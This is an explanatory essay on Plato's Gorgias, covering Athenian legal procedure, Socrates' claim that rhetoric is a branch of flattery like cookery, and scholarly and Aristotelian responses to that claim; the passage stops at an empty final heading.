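# Rhetoric as flattery and the doctor tried before children in Plato's Gorgias

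## What is Plato's Gorgias about, and how did Athenian courts work?

Plato's *Gorgias* is a dialogue about rhetoric, the ability to persuade audiences by speeches, and about whether a life spent gaining power through that ability is a good one. Plato, the Athenian philosopher, wrote it around 380 BC as a script without a narrator. As it opens, Socrates and his friend Chaerephon have just missed a display by Gorgias, a celebrated visiting speaker (447a). Socrates would rather ask Gorgias what his craft is and what it does than hear him perform (447c). The conversation begins with this request for a definition and ends with the judgment of souls after death (523a).

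References such as 447c are Stephanus numbers, which scholars use to cite Plato. They come from the edition that the printer Henri Estienne, known in Latin as Stephanus, published in 1578. The number refers to a page of that edition, and the letter, from a to e, refers to a section of the page. Modern editions and translations print these numbers in the margin, so a reader can find 464d in any version. The *Gorgias* runs from 447a to 527e.

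Plato does not take part in the conversation, and its Socrates is a character modelled on a real man who left no writings. As Ober recounts in *Gadfly on Trial*, a jury of 500 Athenians convicted the historical Socrates of impiety in 399 BC, by 280 votes to 220, and the city executed him. Plato wrote the *Gorgias* roughly twenty years later, so he and his first readers knew the outcome when he had the character Socrates predict how a trial of his would go (521e). We can't tell from the dialogue alone whether the real Socrates said any of this, so it is safest to read "Socrates argues" as "Plato has Socrates argue".

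Socrates questions three people in turn, beginning with Gorgias. Gorgias says that an orator can out-argue any expert in front of a crowd (456c), and that a teacher of rhetoric is no more to blame for a pupil who abuses it than a boxing trainer is for a pupil who hits his father (456d–457c). Socrates then gets him to say that he would teach justice to any pupil who lacked it (460a), and to agree that whoever has learnt what is just is just, and so never wishes to do wrong (460b–c). Gorgias has now contradicted himself, because on this account none of his pupils could abuse rhetoric (460d–461a). The doubtful step in the argument is from knowing what is just to being just, which Gorgias accepts without question.

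Polus, a young admirer of Gorgias, breaks in at 461b. He complains that Gorgias made the fatal concession only out of shame, since nobody likes to deny that he knows what justice is and can teach it (461b–c). When Polus asks Socrates for his own account of rhetoric, Socrates says it is a branch of flattery, not a craft (462b–463b). Polus retorts that orators, like tyrants, can kill, banish and rob whomever they wish (466b–c). Socrates answers that a man who does these things in the false belief that they benefit him is not doing what he wishes, and so has no great power (468c–e). He then argues that doing injustice is worse than suffering it (475e).

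The last and longest conversation is with Callicles, the Athenian hosting Gorgias (447b). Callicles cannot believe that Socrates is serious (481b). He thinks wrongdoing is shameful only by convention, and that by nature the strong should take more than the weak (483b). He warns that if somebody hauled Socrates into court, Socrates would stand there gaping and be put to death (486a–b). Callicles eventually loses patience and tells Socrates to answer his own questions (505d), which Socrates does. Socrates later accepts the prediction about his trial and compares himself to a doctor prosecuted by a cook before a jury of children (521e).

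### Courts without lawyers or judges

Callicles' warning would have sounded like ordinary prudence to an Athenian. The city had no public prosecutors, as Bers and Lanni (2003) explain in *An Introduction to the Athenian Legal System*, and no police to investigate crimes. In a private case the victim brought the suit, or the family if the victim was dead. In a public case, which concerned an offence against the community, any volunteer could prosecute. To deter frivolous charges, the law exposed a prosecutor who won less than a fifth of the votes in a public case to a fine of 1,000 drachmas, which Bers and Lanni put at perhaps 500 days' wages for a skilled workman. The Athenians called a man who abused the right to prosecute a "sycophant", a word not yet connected with flattery.

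Each litigant then had to present his own case, though he could buy a speech from a professional writer and give part of his time to a friend or relative. Speakers never mentioned the speechwriter and often boasted of how little they knew about courts. The court timed speeches with a water-clock, a large pot that drained through a hole into a second pot below, and an attendant stopped the flow while someone read out laws or testimony. Both parties got the same amount of time, according to the Center for Hellenic Studies' *Archaeological Finds Associated with the Lawcourts*, and a trial might last less than half an hour or as long as a full day. The most serious cases got the most time. The *Athenian Constitution* attributed to Aristotle, which describes the system in the later fourth century, reserves the "measured day" for charges that carried penalties such as death, exile or confiscation.

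Athenian juries were very large by modern standards. Every year the city swore in 6,000 male citizens aged thirty or over and drew its juries from them. The smallest jury that Bers and Lanni record had 201 members, and important cases could go before 1,001, 1,501 or 2,001. Jurors were paid less than a labourer's daily wage and probably tended to be poorer than the men they judged. They acted as both judge and jury. The presiding magistrate was a layman chosen by lot, who did not stop speakers from wandering off the point or instruct the jury on the law. Nothing formal prevented a litigant from misquoting a statute. After the speeches the jurors voted, a simple majority decided the case, and there was no appeal.

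Ober describes Athenian jurors as experienced listeners to public speeches who knew the unwritten rules of a courtroom speech and expected litigants to follow them. They were also very noisy. Plato saw the uproar as a symptom of bad justice, but Bers and Lanni suggest that it may have done some good, because jurors without professional guidance could tell one another what they knew about the laws or a dubious witness.

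Policy also depended on speeches. The Assembly, which every adult male citizen could attend, voted on war, treaties, finance and religious festivals, mostly by a show of hands. It held forty regular meetings a year. A Council of 500 prepared the agenda, and at the meeting a herald asked "Who wishes to speak?" (Blackwell 2003, *Athenian Democracy*). For much of the classical era the meeting place, a hillside called the Pnyx, held only about 6,000 people, according to Dickinson College Commentaries. In theory any of them could answer the herald, but trained speakers usually did, according to Cornell College's *Ariadne*. Such speakers were much of the market for a teacher like Gorgias.

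### What Gorgias claims for rhetoric

Gorgias was a real person from Leontini in Sicily. He led an embassy to Athens in 427 BC and by all accounts amazed the Athenians with his speaking. He then lived for decades as a travelling performer and teacher. In the dialogue he is slow to say exactly what he teaches. He first tells Socrates that rhetoric deals with speech (449d), then that its speeches concern "the greatest of human affairs" (451d). Socrates finds this unhelpful because other people could say the same of their own work. An old drinking song ranks the best things in life as health, beauty and honest wealth (451e), so a doctor, a trainer and a money-maker would each claim that his own product was the greatest good (452a–c). Socrates wants to know what Gorgias produces that is better than theirs.

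Gorgias replies that rhetoric is "the ability to persuade with speeches" (452e, trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1925), whether the audience is jurors in court, councillors in the Council, citizens in the Assembly, or any other gathering on public affairs. The rest of the dialogue depends on this definition. He says rhetoric is a cause of freedom for mankind at large and of individuals' dominion over others in their own cities (452d). With this power, he says, "you will have the doctor as your slave", and the trainer too, and the money-maker will find that he has been making money for you (452e).

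All of this describes what the speaker gets. Gorgias does not say whether listening makes the audience better off. The two goods are also hard to reconcile, because one man's dominion over his city would seem to take away some of his fellow citizens' freedom. Gorgias does say later that a speaker should use the power fairly (457b), but he presents fairness as a rule for the user, like a boxer's duty not to hit his friends, rather than as part of what rhetoric is.

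It is unclear how closely Plato's character matches the historical Gorgias. In an ancient story, Gorgias reads the dialogue and remarks that he never said or heard any of it. *Gorgias of Leontini and Plato's Gorgias* (2024), a chapter in Shaw's critical guide, makes a good case that the story misleads. In his *Encomium of Helen*, a showpiece defence of Helen of Troy, Gorgias calls speech a mighty potentate. He compares its effect on the soul to the effect of drugs on the body, some of which end a sickness and others a life. He also says that most people have only opinion to go on about most things, and that speech could not deceive them as it does if they had knowledge. He may not have meant these claims seriously, since his writings are playful and full of paradox. But Plato did not invent the link between persuasion and power or, it seems, the one between persuasion and ignorance.

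### Conviction and teaching

Socrates shortens the definition to "producer of persuasion", and Gorgias agrees that this is the substance of rhetoric (453a). But anyone who teaches also persuades. A teacher of arithmetic persuades his pupils about odd and even numbers (453d–454a), so persuasion alone cannot distinguish rhetoric from other crafts. Gorgias therefore specifies that rhetoric produces the kind of persuasion found in law courts and other crowds, about what is just and unjust (454b).

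Socrates asks whether having learnt something is the same as having come to believe it, and Gorgias thinks not. Socrates agrees, arguing that belief and knowledge must differ because there are false beliefs but no false knowledge (454d). Yet people who have learnt and people who merely believe have both been persuaded. Persuasion therefore comes in two forms, one that produces belief without knowledge and another, teaching, that produces knowledge (454e). Gorgias says that rhetoric in court obviously produces belief without knowledge (454e).

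Socrates's reason is that an orator could not, he supposes, "in a short while instruct such a mass of people in matters so important" (455a). Gorgias agrees at once. The reason fits the Athenian courts well enough, since several hundred men heard two speeches timed by a water-clock and then voted, with no one to explain the law to them.

This claim is weaker than it may look, though. Socrates has just said that conviction can be true (454d), so he has not shown that juries reach wrong verdicts, only that they lack knowledge in his strict sense even when they are right. He also blames the short time and the large number of jurors, and says nothing here about whether they are able to learn. An orator might therefore be able to teach a smaller audience in a longer hearing. Gorgias could also have challenged the point about time. By Bers and Lanni's count, the courts sat on 150 to 200 days a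 year, so a man who served regularly would have heard a great many arguments about justice. Even if no single speech could teach him much, he may have learnt something from years of them.

Socrates points out that when the city appoints doctors or shipbuilders, or plans walls and harbours, it takes advice from people with the relevant skill (455b–c). Plato makes the same point in a passage of the *Protagoras* that Blackwell quotes. On shipbuilding, the Assembly laughs at and shouts down anyone who is not an expert, however rich or well-born, but on governing the city it listens to a shoemaker as readily as a merchant (319b–d). Gorgias replies to Socrates that Athens owes its arsenals, walls and harbours to the advice of Themistocles and Pericles, who were statesmen and orators, not its builders (455d–e).

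Gorgias says that he has often gone with his brother Herodicus, a doctor (448b), to see patients who refused medicine or surgery, and persuaded them when the doctor could not (456b). In these cases rhetoric helps medicine. But he then claims that if an orator and a doctor competed before an assembly for the post of public physician, the doctor would be "nowhere" and the orator would get the job if he wanted it (456b–c).

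Gorgias has said that the orator is more convincing than the doctor "to the crowd". Socrates suggests that this means "to the ignorant", since the orator would hardly be more convincing to doctors (459a). Gorgias agrees, and accepts that a man who does not know will therefore convince others who do not know better than an expert can (459b). He sees nothing wrong with this, and thinks it very convenient that an orator can match every professional after learning just one art (459c).

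## Why does Socrates call rhetoric a knack of flattery?

By 462b Gorgias has admitted that an orator beats an expert only in front of people who lack the expert's knowledge, and Polus has taken over the argument. When Polus asks what Socrates thinks rhetoric is, Socrates replies that it is no craft at all (462b), but the thing that Polus said in a recent treatise had "made art" (462c).

Socrates calls rhetoric an *empeiria*, the Greek word for experience, which Lamb translates as "habitude" and many others as "knack". Polus used the same word early in the dialogue, when he declared that people had discovered the crafts through experience, and that experience guides life by craft while inexperience leaves it to chance (448c). Polus thinks crafts grow out of experience. Socrates uses his word for a practice that is based on experience but never became a craft.

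Socrates says this knack produces "gratification and pleasure" (462c). Polus asks whether it is a fine thing to be able to please people. Socrates replies that he hasn't yet said what rhetoric is, so it is too early to ask whether it is fine (462c–d). Polus made the same mistake at the start, when he praised Gorgias's craft without naming it (448e). Socrates then gets Polus to ask him about cookery, and says that it too is a knack of producing gratification and pleasure (462d–e). Polus concludes that cookery and rhetoric are the same thing, but Socrates says they are parts of the same practice (462e).

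Socrates is reluctant to name that practice in front of Gorgias, who might think he was mocking his profession, and adds that he doesn't know whether this is the rhetoric Gorgias practises (462e–463a). When Gorgias tells him to go ahead, Socrates says that the practice involves no craft, only a shrewd and bold mind with a natural talent for dealing with people, and he calls it flattery (463a). Its four branches are cookery, rhetoric, cosmetics and sophistry (463b). Rhetoric, he says, is "a semblance of a branch of politics" (463d), meaning an unreal image or counterfeit, according to a note in Lamb's translation. Gorgias admits that he can't follow this (463d–e), and Socrates explains the phrase in a long speech that runs to 465e.

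Socrates says he doesn't know what Gorgias practises, which limits his target, because the definition is then his own and Gorgias could disown it. *The Mistranslation of Rhētorikē*, a dissertation on 462b–466a, argues more radically that the Greeks had only an adjective, "rhetorical", and no concept of rhetoric as a thing in itself. On this view, translators who make *rhētorikē* a noun here mislead readers about what Socrates calls flattery. Grammar alone can't settle this, because the Greek names for medicine and cookery in the same speech are adjectives of the same type, and Socrates is clearly talking about medicine and cookery.

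### Four crafts and four imitations

Socrates begins by claiming that body and soul each have a good condition, and that each can seem to be in it when it isn't. Many people look fit when they aren't, and only a doctor or trainer would easily notice (464a). Gorgias agrees about both body and soul. Socrates gives no example of a soul that merely seems healthy and no argument that there are any.

Socrates uses the example to claim that how a body or soul looks can differ from its real condition, and that most people cannot tell when it does. The rest of the speech depends on both claims, because if anyone could easily check the condition of a body or soul, a practice that produced only the look of health would not fool people for long.

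Socrates next divides the crafts that actually produce good condition. He calls the craft that cares for the soul politics. The craft that cares for the body has no single name, but its two branches are gymnastics and medicine. Politics also has two branches: legislation, which corresponds to gymnastics, and justice, which corresponds to medicine (464b). By "politics" Socrates means improving people's souls, not winning office. According to another note in Lamb's Plato, "justice" here means the administration of justice, the work that courts are supposed to do.

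Socrates doesn't explain at 464b how the two branches in each pair differ, but the natural reading is that gymnastics and legislation build up a good condition, while medicine and justice restore it. This fits his later description of a good orator, who wants justice to arise in his fellow citizens' souls and injustice to be removed (504e). He says the paired branches overlap because they deal with the same thing (464c). Renaud cites the passage as an example of division, the method of defining something by splitting a larger kind into smaller ones.

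Each of the four crafts has an imitation. Socrates pairs legislation with sophistry, the work of the sophists, professional teachers who charged fees and often promised to prepare young men for public life.

| Cares for | Craft | What the craft does | Imitation | What the imitator offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Gymnastics | Makes bodies beautiful and strong (452b) | Cosmetics | The look of beauty, through colour, polish and dress (465b) |
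| Body | Medicine | Produces health (452a) | Cookery | Pleasant food, with a claim to know which foods are best (464d) |
| Soul | Legislation | Gives the soul order and lawfulness (504d) | Sophistry | Socrates does not say |
| Soul | Justice | Removes injustice from the soul (504e) | Rhetoric | Belief about right and wrong, without teaching (455a) |

The last two columns are uneven because Socrates describes in some detail how cosmetics and cookery mislead people, but says almost nothing in this speech about how sophistry and rhetoric do. The entry for rhetoric comes from what Gorgias conceded earlier.

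### How an imitation passes for the craft

Socrates personifies flattery as an impostor. She notices the four crafts by guesswork, without knowledge, then divides herself into four, creeps into each craft and pretends to be it. She cares nothing for what is best, and baits foolish people with whatever is most pleasant at the moment, so that they come to think her worth more than anything (464c–d).

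Socrates pairs each craft with a practice that works with the same material and whose practitioners claim the craft's authority. Cooks and doctors, for example, both deal with food. A cook who said only that his fish tasted good would deceive nobody, but the cook in Socrates's example also claims to know which foods are best for the body (464d), a claim about health, the doctor's subject. The pleasure his food gives isn't itself a lie, but it makes people willing to believe this claim, to the point that a doctor competing against him before boys would starve (464d–e).

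An Athenian could easily have mistaken a cook's advice for a doctor's. Möbus, in *Socrates on Cookery and Rhetoric*, explains that Greek medicine had three branches: drugs, surgery and regimen, which included diet. Cookbooks were then a new kind of writing, and their writers modelled them on manuals in other fields, including instructions for treating the sick. She also reports a suggestion that cooks with growing professional pride tried to liken their work to medicine, but warns that the literary sources may not show what most people thought.

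Cosmetics do harm in a slightly different way. Socrates calls them rascally and ignoble, but his objection is that people who take on a borrowed beauty neglect the natural beauty they would gain from exercise (465b). So an imitation can hurt people without being poisonous, by making the real thing seem unnecessary.

Some details suggest that the imitator needn't be a liar, although the word "pretends" suggests that he is. Flattery works by guesswork, and Socrates says shortly afterwards that sophists and orators don't know what to make of each other (465c). A cook could sincerely believe that his dishes were good for people and still fit the description. His customers could then know that he was honest without knowing whether he was right.

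### The charge about pleasure and the charge about causes

At 465a Socrates calls flattery a disgrace because it aims at the pleasant and ignores the best. He also says it is not a craft, because it can give no account of the real nature of the things it applies and so cannot state the cause of any of them. He refuses to call anything irrational a craft.

One of these charges can apply without the other. A cook who knows exactly why salt and fat please the tongue, and uses this knowledge with no thought for his guests' health, can explain what he does but is still a flatterer. A village healer who wants her patients to recover and gives them a herb that works, without knowing why, has a knack but isn't flattering anyone. Socrates doesn't discuss cases like these. He treats cookery as guilty of both charges and medicine as guilty of neither, since medicine aims at health and doctors can explain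 their treatments.

The charge about pleasure assumes that the pleasant and the good are different, which Socrates has not yet defended at 465a. If whatever pleased people were good for them, a cook who aimed at pleasure could hardly miss what was best. Socrates argues for the difference only later, against Callicles, who eventually concedes that some pleasures are good and others bad (499c–d). Callicles also agrees that people should seek pleasure for the sake of the good, not the other way round, and that picking out the good pleasures takes professional skill (500a). After these concessions, Socrates returns to cookery and repeats both charges.

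In the second version of the charge about causes, Socrates says that medicine has investigated the nature of the person it treats and the cause of what it does, and can give an account of each. Cookery hasn't investigated the nature or cause even of pleasure, and relies on routine and the memory of what usually happens (501a). The first version could be read as accusing the cook only of ignorance about nutrition. The second adds that he doesn't understand pleasure, the one thing he reliably produces. This claim is harsher but easier to refute, because a single cook who understood why his food was delicious would be a counterexample.

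Socrates then defines flattery in general as serving the pleasure of a body, a soul or anything else without regard for better and worse (501c). This definition concerns only the aim, so an orator who understood his audience's psychology perfectly would still be a flatterer if he used that understanding merely to please them, however craftlike his methods.

Callicles accepts the definition, but his agreement gives it little support. Socrates has just begged him not to give answers he doesn't believe (500b). Callicles agrees anyway, and says he is doing so to finish the argument and to gratify Gorgias (501c). Later he says he gave all these answers only to oblige Gorgias (505c), which comes close to flattery as Socrates defines it.

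### What the proportions assert

To keep things short, Socrates offers to put his view "like a geometer" (465b), and states two proportions (465c):

- As cosmetics is to gymnastics, so sophistry is to legislation.
- As cookery is to medicine, so rhetoric is to justice.

In a proportion, two pairs stand in the same relation, though the things themselves need not be alike. In the one about cosmetics, sophistry gives the soul something that looks like what good laws would give it, just as paint gives the body something that looks like what exercise would. In the one about cookery, rhetoric offers people pleasant speeches when their souls need correction, just as cooks offer pleasant food when bodies need treatment. These glosses add a good deal to the bare proportions Socrates states, but they explain why he won't let Polus identify rhetoric with cookery. When Polus later sums up the speech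 as "rhetoric is flattery", Socrates corrects him again and says that it is a branch of flattery (466a).

Greek geometers also knew that the middle terms of a proportion could change places. If cookery is to medicine as rhetoric is to justice, then cookery is to rhetoric as medicine is to justice. Socrates uses this second form when he says that rhetoric is to the soul what cookery is to the body (465d).

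Stating the argument as a proportion makes it look stronger than it is. Someone who knows three terms of a proportion can work out the fourth, and Socrates begins with cookery because everybody knows what cooks do. But this works only if orators treat justice as cooks treat medicine, and Socrates needs separate evidence for that because a proportion cannot establish it.

Socrates has some grounds for the charge, since Gorgias has agreed that an orator gives courts belief about right and wrong without knowledge (455a). This supports the idea that rhetoric claims an authority it lacks. However, Gorgias said that orators aim to persuade, and to gain freedom and power by it (452d–e), not that they aim to please. Socrates introduces the idea that rhetoric produces pleasure at 462c, without arguing for it.

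Socrates argues the point to Callicles by way of music and the theatre. Callicles agrees that flute-playing, harp contests and choral songs aim only at pleasure (501d–e). Socrates jokes that one singer, Meles, may not have aimed even at that, since his singing pained the audience (502a). Callicles also agrees that tragedy seeks to gratify its spectators rather than to improve them (502b–c). Socrates says that tragedy without its melody, rhythm and metre is only speeches to a large crowd, so it is a kind of public speaking, and a flattering one (502c–d). He then asks whether orators who address the Athenian people aim to make the citizens as good as possible or only to gratify them (502e).

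Callicles has given way on every earlier example, but he objects that this question is not so simple, because some speakers care about the citizens and others don't (503a). Socrates agrees, and says that if there are two kinds of rhetoric, one is flattery and the other is noble, and the noble kind tries to make the citizens' souls as good as possible and says what is best whether or not the hearers like it (503a). He challenges Callicles to name one such orator (503b). Callicles can't name a living one, so he offers Themistocles, Cimon, Miltiades and Pericles, but Socrates says he cannot find this skill in any of them (503c–d).

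Socrates seemed to be giving Polus a definition of rhetoric that makes every orator a flatterer. With Callicles, he makes a claim only about the orators Athens has actually had, which one good orator among them would be enough to refute.

### If the body were the judge

Straight after the proportions, Socrates admits that people confuse sophists with orators, who work in the same field and on the same subjects (465c). He explains this with an example about the body. The soul governs the body, and it examines cookery and medicine and tells them apart. If the body governed itself and judged the two by the gratification they gave it, he says, everything would be jumbled together, with no distinction between what is medicinal, what is healthy and what is tasty (465c–d). He compares this to the teaching of Anaxagoras, an older contemporary, that all things were originally mixed.

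The body in this thought experiment can judge things only by how much it enjoys them. It could rank a bitter drug, a plain meal and a rich fish dish from least to most pleasant, but it couldn't tell that the drug would cure it. Medicine would still differ from cookery, because only medicine would make the patient well, but the body couldn't detect the difference.

So a body in charge of itself would be worse off than the boys who prefer the cook to the doctor. The boys at least try to decide which man understands food, though they get it wrong. A body that judged only by its own pleasure couldn't ask that question. It would like some things more than others, without knowing that some of them had a purpose other than pleasure.

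Socrates says that people do confuse sophists with orators, but that cookery and medicine would be confused if the soul weren't in command of the body. He doesn't explain the difference, but the thought experiment suggests a reason. The soul judges for the body by a standard other than the body's enjoyment, and in this passage nothing above the soul does the same for it. A soul that judges speeches by how much it enjoys them is like a body judging its own food, and it would have to find some other standard for itself.

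Socrates credits the soul here, though, only with being able to tell cookery from medicine, that is, to recognise that one aims at taste and the other at health. This is much easier than knowing which dishes are healthy, and he has said that even a body's real condition is hard for anyone but a doctor or trainer to see (464a). A person might know how cookery differs from medicine and still be unable to tell whether someone was giving good advice about fish.

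### What the cook was cooking

Lamb's translation calls the doctor's rival a cook, but several English versions and commentaries call him a pastry chef. Möbus lists Zeyl, Moss and Irani as examples, along with Nichols, who translates the word as "cookery" but interprets it as pastry baking. Möbus argues that this reading is wrong and that it affects how readers understand the attack on rhetoric.

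The Greek word is *opsopoios*, a maker of *opson*. A typical Greek meal consisted of a staple (usually barley bread or barley cakes), drink, and *opson*, which meant anything people ate with the staple. Socrates's examples in the *Republic* are salt, olives, cheese, boiled roots and vegetables (372c), and elsewhere the word covers onions and all sorts of fish. Möbus compares it to the stews and salads that come on top of the flatbread in an Ethiopian meal. *Opson* could be as plain as a boiled root, but professional cooks made elaborate and especially delicious kinds.

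There is strong evidence that the cooks Socrates has in mind were not pastry cooks. He names one of them, Mithaikos, who wrote a famous cookbook (518b). The only recipe of his that survives is for fish. Refined sugar was not widely available in classical Athens, and according to Möbus the nearest thing to pastry was a kind of pancake sweetened with honey.

Möbus infers that Socrates grants that Athens needs speeches, just as people need *opson*, the part of the main meal eaten with bread. No one can live on bread alone. If orators instead resembled pastry chefs, Socrates would seem to imply that a healthy city has no use for speeches, since nobody needs pastries and eating too many is bad for people. On her reading, speeches and *opson* are neutral in themselves but become dangerous when professionals prepare them for the greatest possible pleasure and serve them to everyone without guidance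 from real experts on the body and the soul.

Möbus therefore disagrees with Moss about whether an expert could use a flatterer's help. Moss (2007) held that Socrates could no more turn to an orator than a doctor could turn to a pastry chef, who might sweeten the medicine but would strengthen the patient's unhealthy appetites. Möbus replies that a doctor might well want help from someone who could make healthy food taste good. If every pleasure in eating strengthened bad appetites in everybody, Socrates ought to recommend avoiding pleasant meals as far as possible, and he doesn't. He says that pleasures that produce health are good (499d). He also says that gymnastics and medicine are the rightful mistresses of the body's other, menial arts (518a), which suggests that cookery has a proper place under their direction.

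Möbus seems right about the translation, and right that the comparison gives no reason to abolish speeches, but it is less clear that her reading makes Socrates much gentler. Neither of his charges depends on what the cook serves. He still calls rhetoric base (463d) and a disgrace (465a), and he says that cooks like Mithaikos fatten people's bodies and destroy the flesh they had before (518c). Möbus herself concludes that conventional orators such as Gorgias contribute nothing to the human good. In one respect her reading makes the danger worse, because people can avoid a flatterer who makes only pastry more easily than one who supplies part of their dinner every day.

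Her milder reading also requires a good kind of public speaking, to match the dish that is both healthy and pleasant. She finds it in the noble rhetoric of 503a, which Socrates later calls true rhetoric (517a). Dow (2024), in *What Is True Rhetoric in Plato's Gorgias?*, denies that what Socrates commends under such names is a kind of public speechmaking. The text gives some support to both views. Socrates introduces noble rhetoric while discussing speeches to the Athenian people, and he describes it as saying what is best to one's hearers (502e–503a), which sounds like public speaking. But he goes on to describe the good orator's work as including everything the man does, gives and takes away, as well as the words he applies to people's souls (504d).

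## Is Socrates right that rhetoric is not a craft?

Socrates objects that rhetoric aims at pleasure and that orators cannot explain what they do. Either objection could apply to an orator without the other. The first assumes that a skill has an aim of its own, whatever the person using it wants, which Gorgias had in effect already denied.

### Does a skill have an aim?

Gorgias's example is a man who learns boxing and then hits his father and mother (456d). Nobody concludes that the city should expel its boxing trainers. They taught the skill for self-defence against enemies and wrongdoers, and the pupil misused it, so the wickedness is his and not the teacher's or the art's (456e–457a). Gorgias says the same of rhetoric. An orator could take away a doctor's good name, but that gives him no right to do it (457b). If this is correct, it is a mistake to call rhetoric itself flattery. An orator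 who flatters a jury uses the same skill as one who persuades a sick man to accept surgery, as Gorgias did with his brother's patients.

Barney argues in *Gorgias' Defense* that this defence fails completely and that Plato meant readers to see it fail. People don't blame the trainer, she says, because pupils who beat up their parents are too rare for any trainer to foresee, but orators who abuse their skill are not rare. Gorgias must expect the complaint, since he defends teachers of rhetoric before anybody in the room has criticised them, yet he mentions nothing he does to make sure his pupils behave. He has also just told an audience full of likely pupils that an orator can beat any professional to a job (456c), and Barney compares the warning that follows to the fine print on an overpromoted drug. She also hears an echo of Aristophanes's comedy the *Clouds*, in which a young man learns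 public speaking from Socrates, beats his father and proves by argument that the beating was just, and the father burns down Socrates's house.

These are good objections to Gorgias as a teacher, but they are weaker against his account of the skill. Irwin, whom Barney quotes, compares Gorgias to a dealer who sells guns knowing that the buyers will commit murder. Such a dealer deserves blame, but it doesn't follow that murder is what guns are for. Later defenders of rhetoric relied more on this point than on the teacher's good intentions. Isocrates, who taught rhetoric in Athens in Plato's time, said that people also misuse wealth, strength and courage, but nobody calls those bad. In his *Rhetoric*, Plato's pupil Aristotle applied the point to every good thing except virtue, and added that the most useful things, such as health and generalship, can do the most harm (1355b).

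Barney thinks this is a reasonably effective answer to an objection Plato never made, that rhetoric is bad because bad men sometimes use it. Socrates thinks rhetoric consists in pleasing a crowd while passing for an authority on justice, just as medicine consists in curing people. A doctor may practise only for the money, or even poison a patient, but the aim of medicine is still health.

The answer then depends on how we decide what a practice is for. Medicine is an easy case, because everyone in the dialogue agrees that it is for health. Gorgias defined rhetoric by its power to persuade (453a), and persuasion can leave the hearer better or worse off. This definition gives Socrates no reason to say that rhetoric aims at pleasure, and Gorgias's work with the sick is a counterexample, since he persuaded patients to accept surgery and cautery, which nobody enjoys. But the definition doesn't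 help Gorgias much either. By Socrates's standard, a craft aims at the good of whatever it works on, and a skill defined by persuasion has no such aim, even if everyone who has it is kind. So Socrates overstates the charge about pleasure, but he could fairly make the weaker charge that nothing in rhetoric as Gorgias defines it directs an orator towards the good of his audience.

### Does Gorgias have to teach justice?

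Gorgias could have accepted the weaker charge and said that he teaches a neutral skill, as a boxing trainer does, and leaves justice to parents and the laws. Socrates makes this hard by asking whether an orator only seems to know about justice, as he only seems to know about medicine (459d). He then asks whether pupils must know about justice before they come to Gorgias, or whether Gorgias will teach them, or will only make them seem good to the crowd (459e). Gorgias answers that a pupil who happens not to know about justice will learn about it from him too (460a).

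Socrates then argues by examples. Someone who has learnt building is a builder, someone who has learnt music is a musician, and someone who has learnt medicine is a doctor, so someone who has learnt what is just is just (460b). Since a just man never wishes to do wrong (460c), this contradicts the boxer comparison. Barney reduces the contradiction to three statements, all of which Gorgias has accepted:

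1. Orators have learnt justice.
2. Anyone who has learnt justice acts justly.
3. Orators sometimes act unjustly.

Any two of these statements rule out the third. Some modern interpreters agree with Polus that Gorgias accepted the statement about learning justice only out of shame (461b–c). Dodds, who edited the *Gorgias*, pointed out that in Plato's *Meno* a pupil of Gorgias says his teacher makes no such claim (95c).

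Commentators are often more puzzled that Gorgias accepts the statement about acting justly. The examples don't support it well. A man who has learnt building and gives it up still has everything that made him a builder, because the word describes what he is able to do. "Just" also describes what a person chooses to do, so a man could know exactly which acts are just and choose others. Socrates believes knowledge is enough to make someone virtuous, but Cooper objects that he has given Gorgias no reason to believe it. Dodds thought the idea was closer to ordinary Greek thinking about conduct than commentators tend to assume, which would make Gorgias's agreement less strange but would not improve the argument.

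Barney has a different explanation. Gorgias excused himself by saying that he hands over his skill for just use. This excuse requires some reason to expect that his pupils will behave justly, and the obvious reason is that learning rhetoric makes them just. If he said instead that they learn what is just and may well ignore it, his lessons in justice would not excuse him. In her view, Gorgias is in trouble because he wants rhetoric to be both a tool for mastering other people and an expertise in justice that serves the community as medicine does. She grants that the refutation works only against someone who wants both, so an orator can escape it by settling for one, as Polus does.

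Barney seems right about why Gorgias agrees, but her explanation limits what Socrates has shown. He has exposed a contradiction only in a teacher who wants credit for his pupils' justice and no blame for their crimes. An orator who claims no special knowledge of justice hasn't contradicted himself, so Socrates still has to show that this orator's skill isn't a craft.

### Aristotle on why some speakers succeed

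Socrates denies that rhetoric is a craft because, he claims, it works by routine and cannot explain its results (465a, 501a). Aristotle answers this charge at the start of the *Rhetoric*. Socrates had called rhetoric the counterpart of cookery in the soul (465d), and Aristotle uses the same Greek word, *antistrophos*, to call it the counterpart of dialectic, the practice of arguing for and against a claim by question and answer.

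Aristotle argues that everybody tries at times to defend himself or accuse others, some at random and others through practice. Both kinds sometimes succeed, so it must be possible to ask why, and everyone will agree that answering that question is the function of a craft (1354a). Aristotle can therefore admit that many good speakers have only a knack and still hold that a craft of speaking is possible. In a passage of the *Metaphysics* that *Aristotle terms* quotes, he says more generally that a craft arises when many notions gained by experience produce one universal judgement about a class of things (981a). This is close to what Polus said about experience at the beginning of the dialogue (448c).

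Aristotle also sketches an explanation of persuasion. People are most fully persuaded when they think something has been demonstrated, so the core of persuasion is the enthymeme, his name for an orator's version of a deductive argument (1355a). He complains that earlier handbooks ignored enthymemes and taught speakers to stir up pity and anger, which he compares to warping a carpenter's rule before using it. He approves of the Areopagus, an old Athenian court, for forbidding speakers to wander off the point (1354a). His opinion of earlier rhetoric teachers is nearly as low as Socrates's, partly for the same reasons.

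The argument from success does show that a theory of persuasion is possible, but it applies equally to cookery. Some cooks please their guests by luck and others by practice, so somebody could find out why they succeed, and cookery would become a craft. Perhaps Socrates could accept this. At 501a he says only that cookery has not investigated the nature of pleasure, which leaves open whether it could. But then the charge about causes applies only to the cooks and orators of his day, and an orator who had studied Aristotle could escape it.

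Aristotle's other reason to think well of rhetoric concerns its aim. He holds that true and just things naturally tend to win, so when judges decide wrongly the speakers must be to blame (1355a). If he is right, someone who studies what persuades people will usually end up on the side of the truth. But much in the same chapter counts against this. Aristotle says that friendship, hatred and self-interest often stop jurors from seeing the truth clearly, that speakers succeed in court by winning over the listener (1354b), and that even a speaker with the most exact knowledge cannot instruct some audiences (1355a). The tendency he describes may be real, but it seems weakest in the courts, where Athenian orators did much of their work.

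Aristotle is close to Gorgias on whether aims belong to skills or to people. He says that a man is a sophist because of his moral purpose, not his ability, while a man can be called a rhetorician for either (1355b). An ancient marginal note on 457a, in the collection *VII. Gorgias*, credits both Aristotle and Gorgias with the view that good and corrupt orators have the same knowledge but make different choices.

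### Failed orators and dangerous drugs

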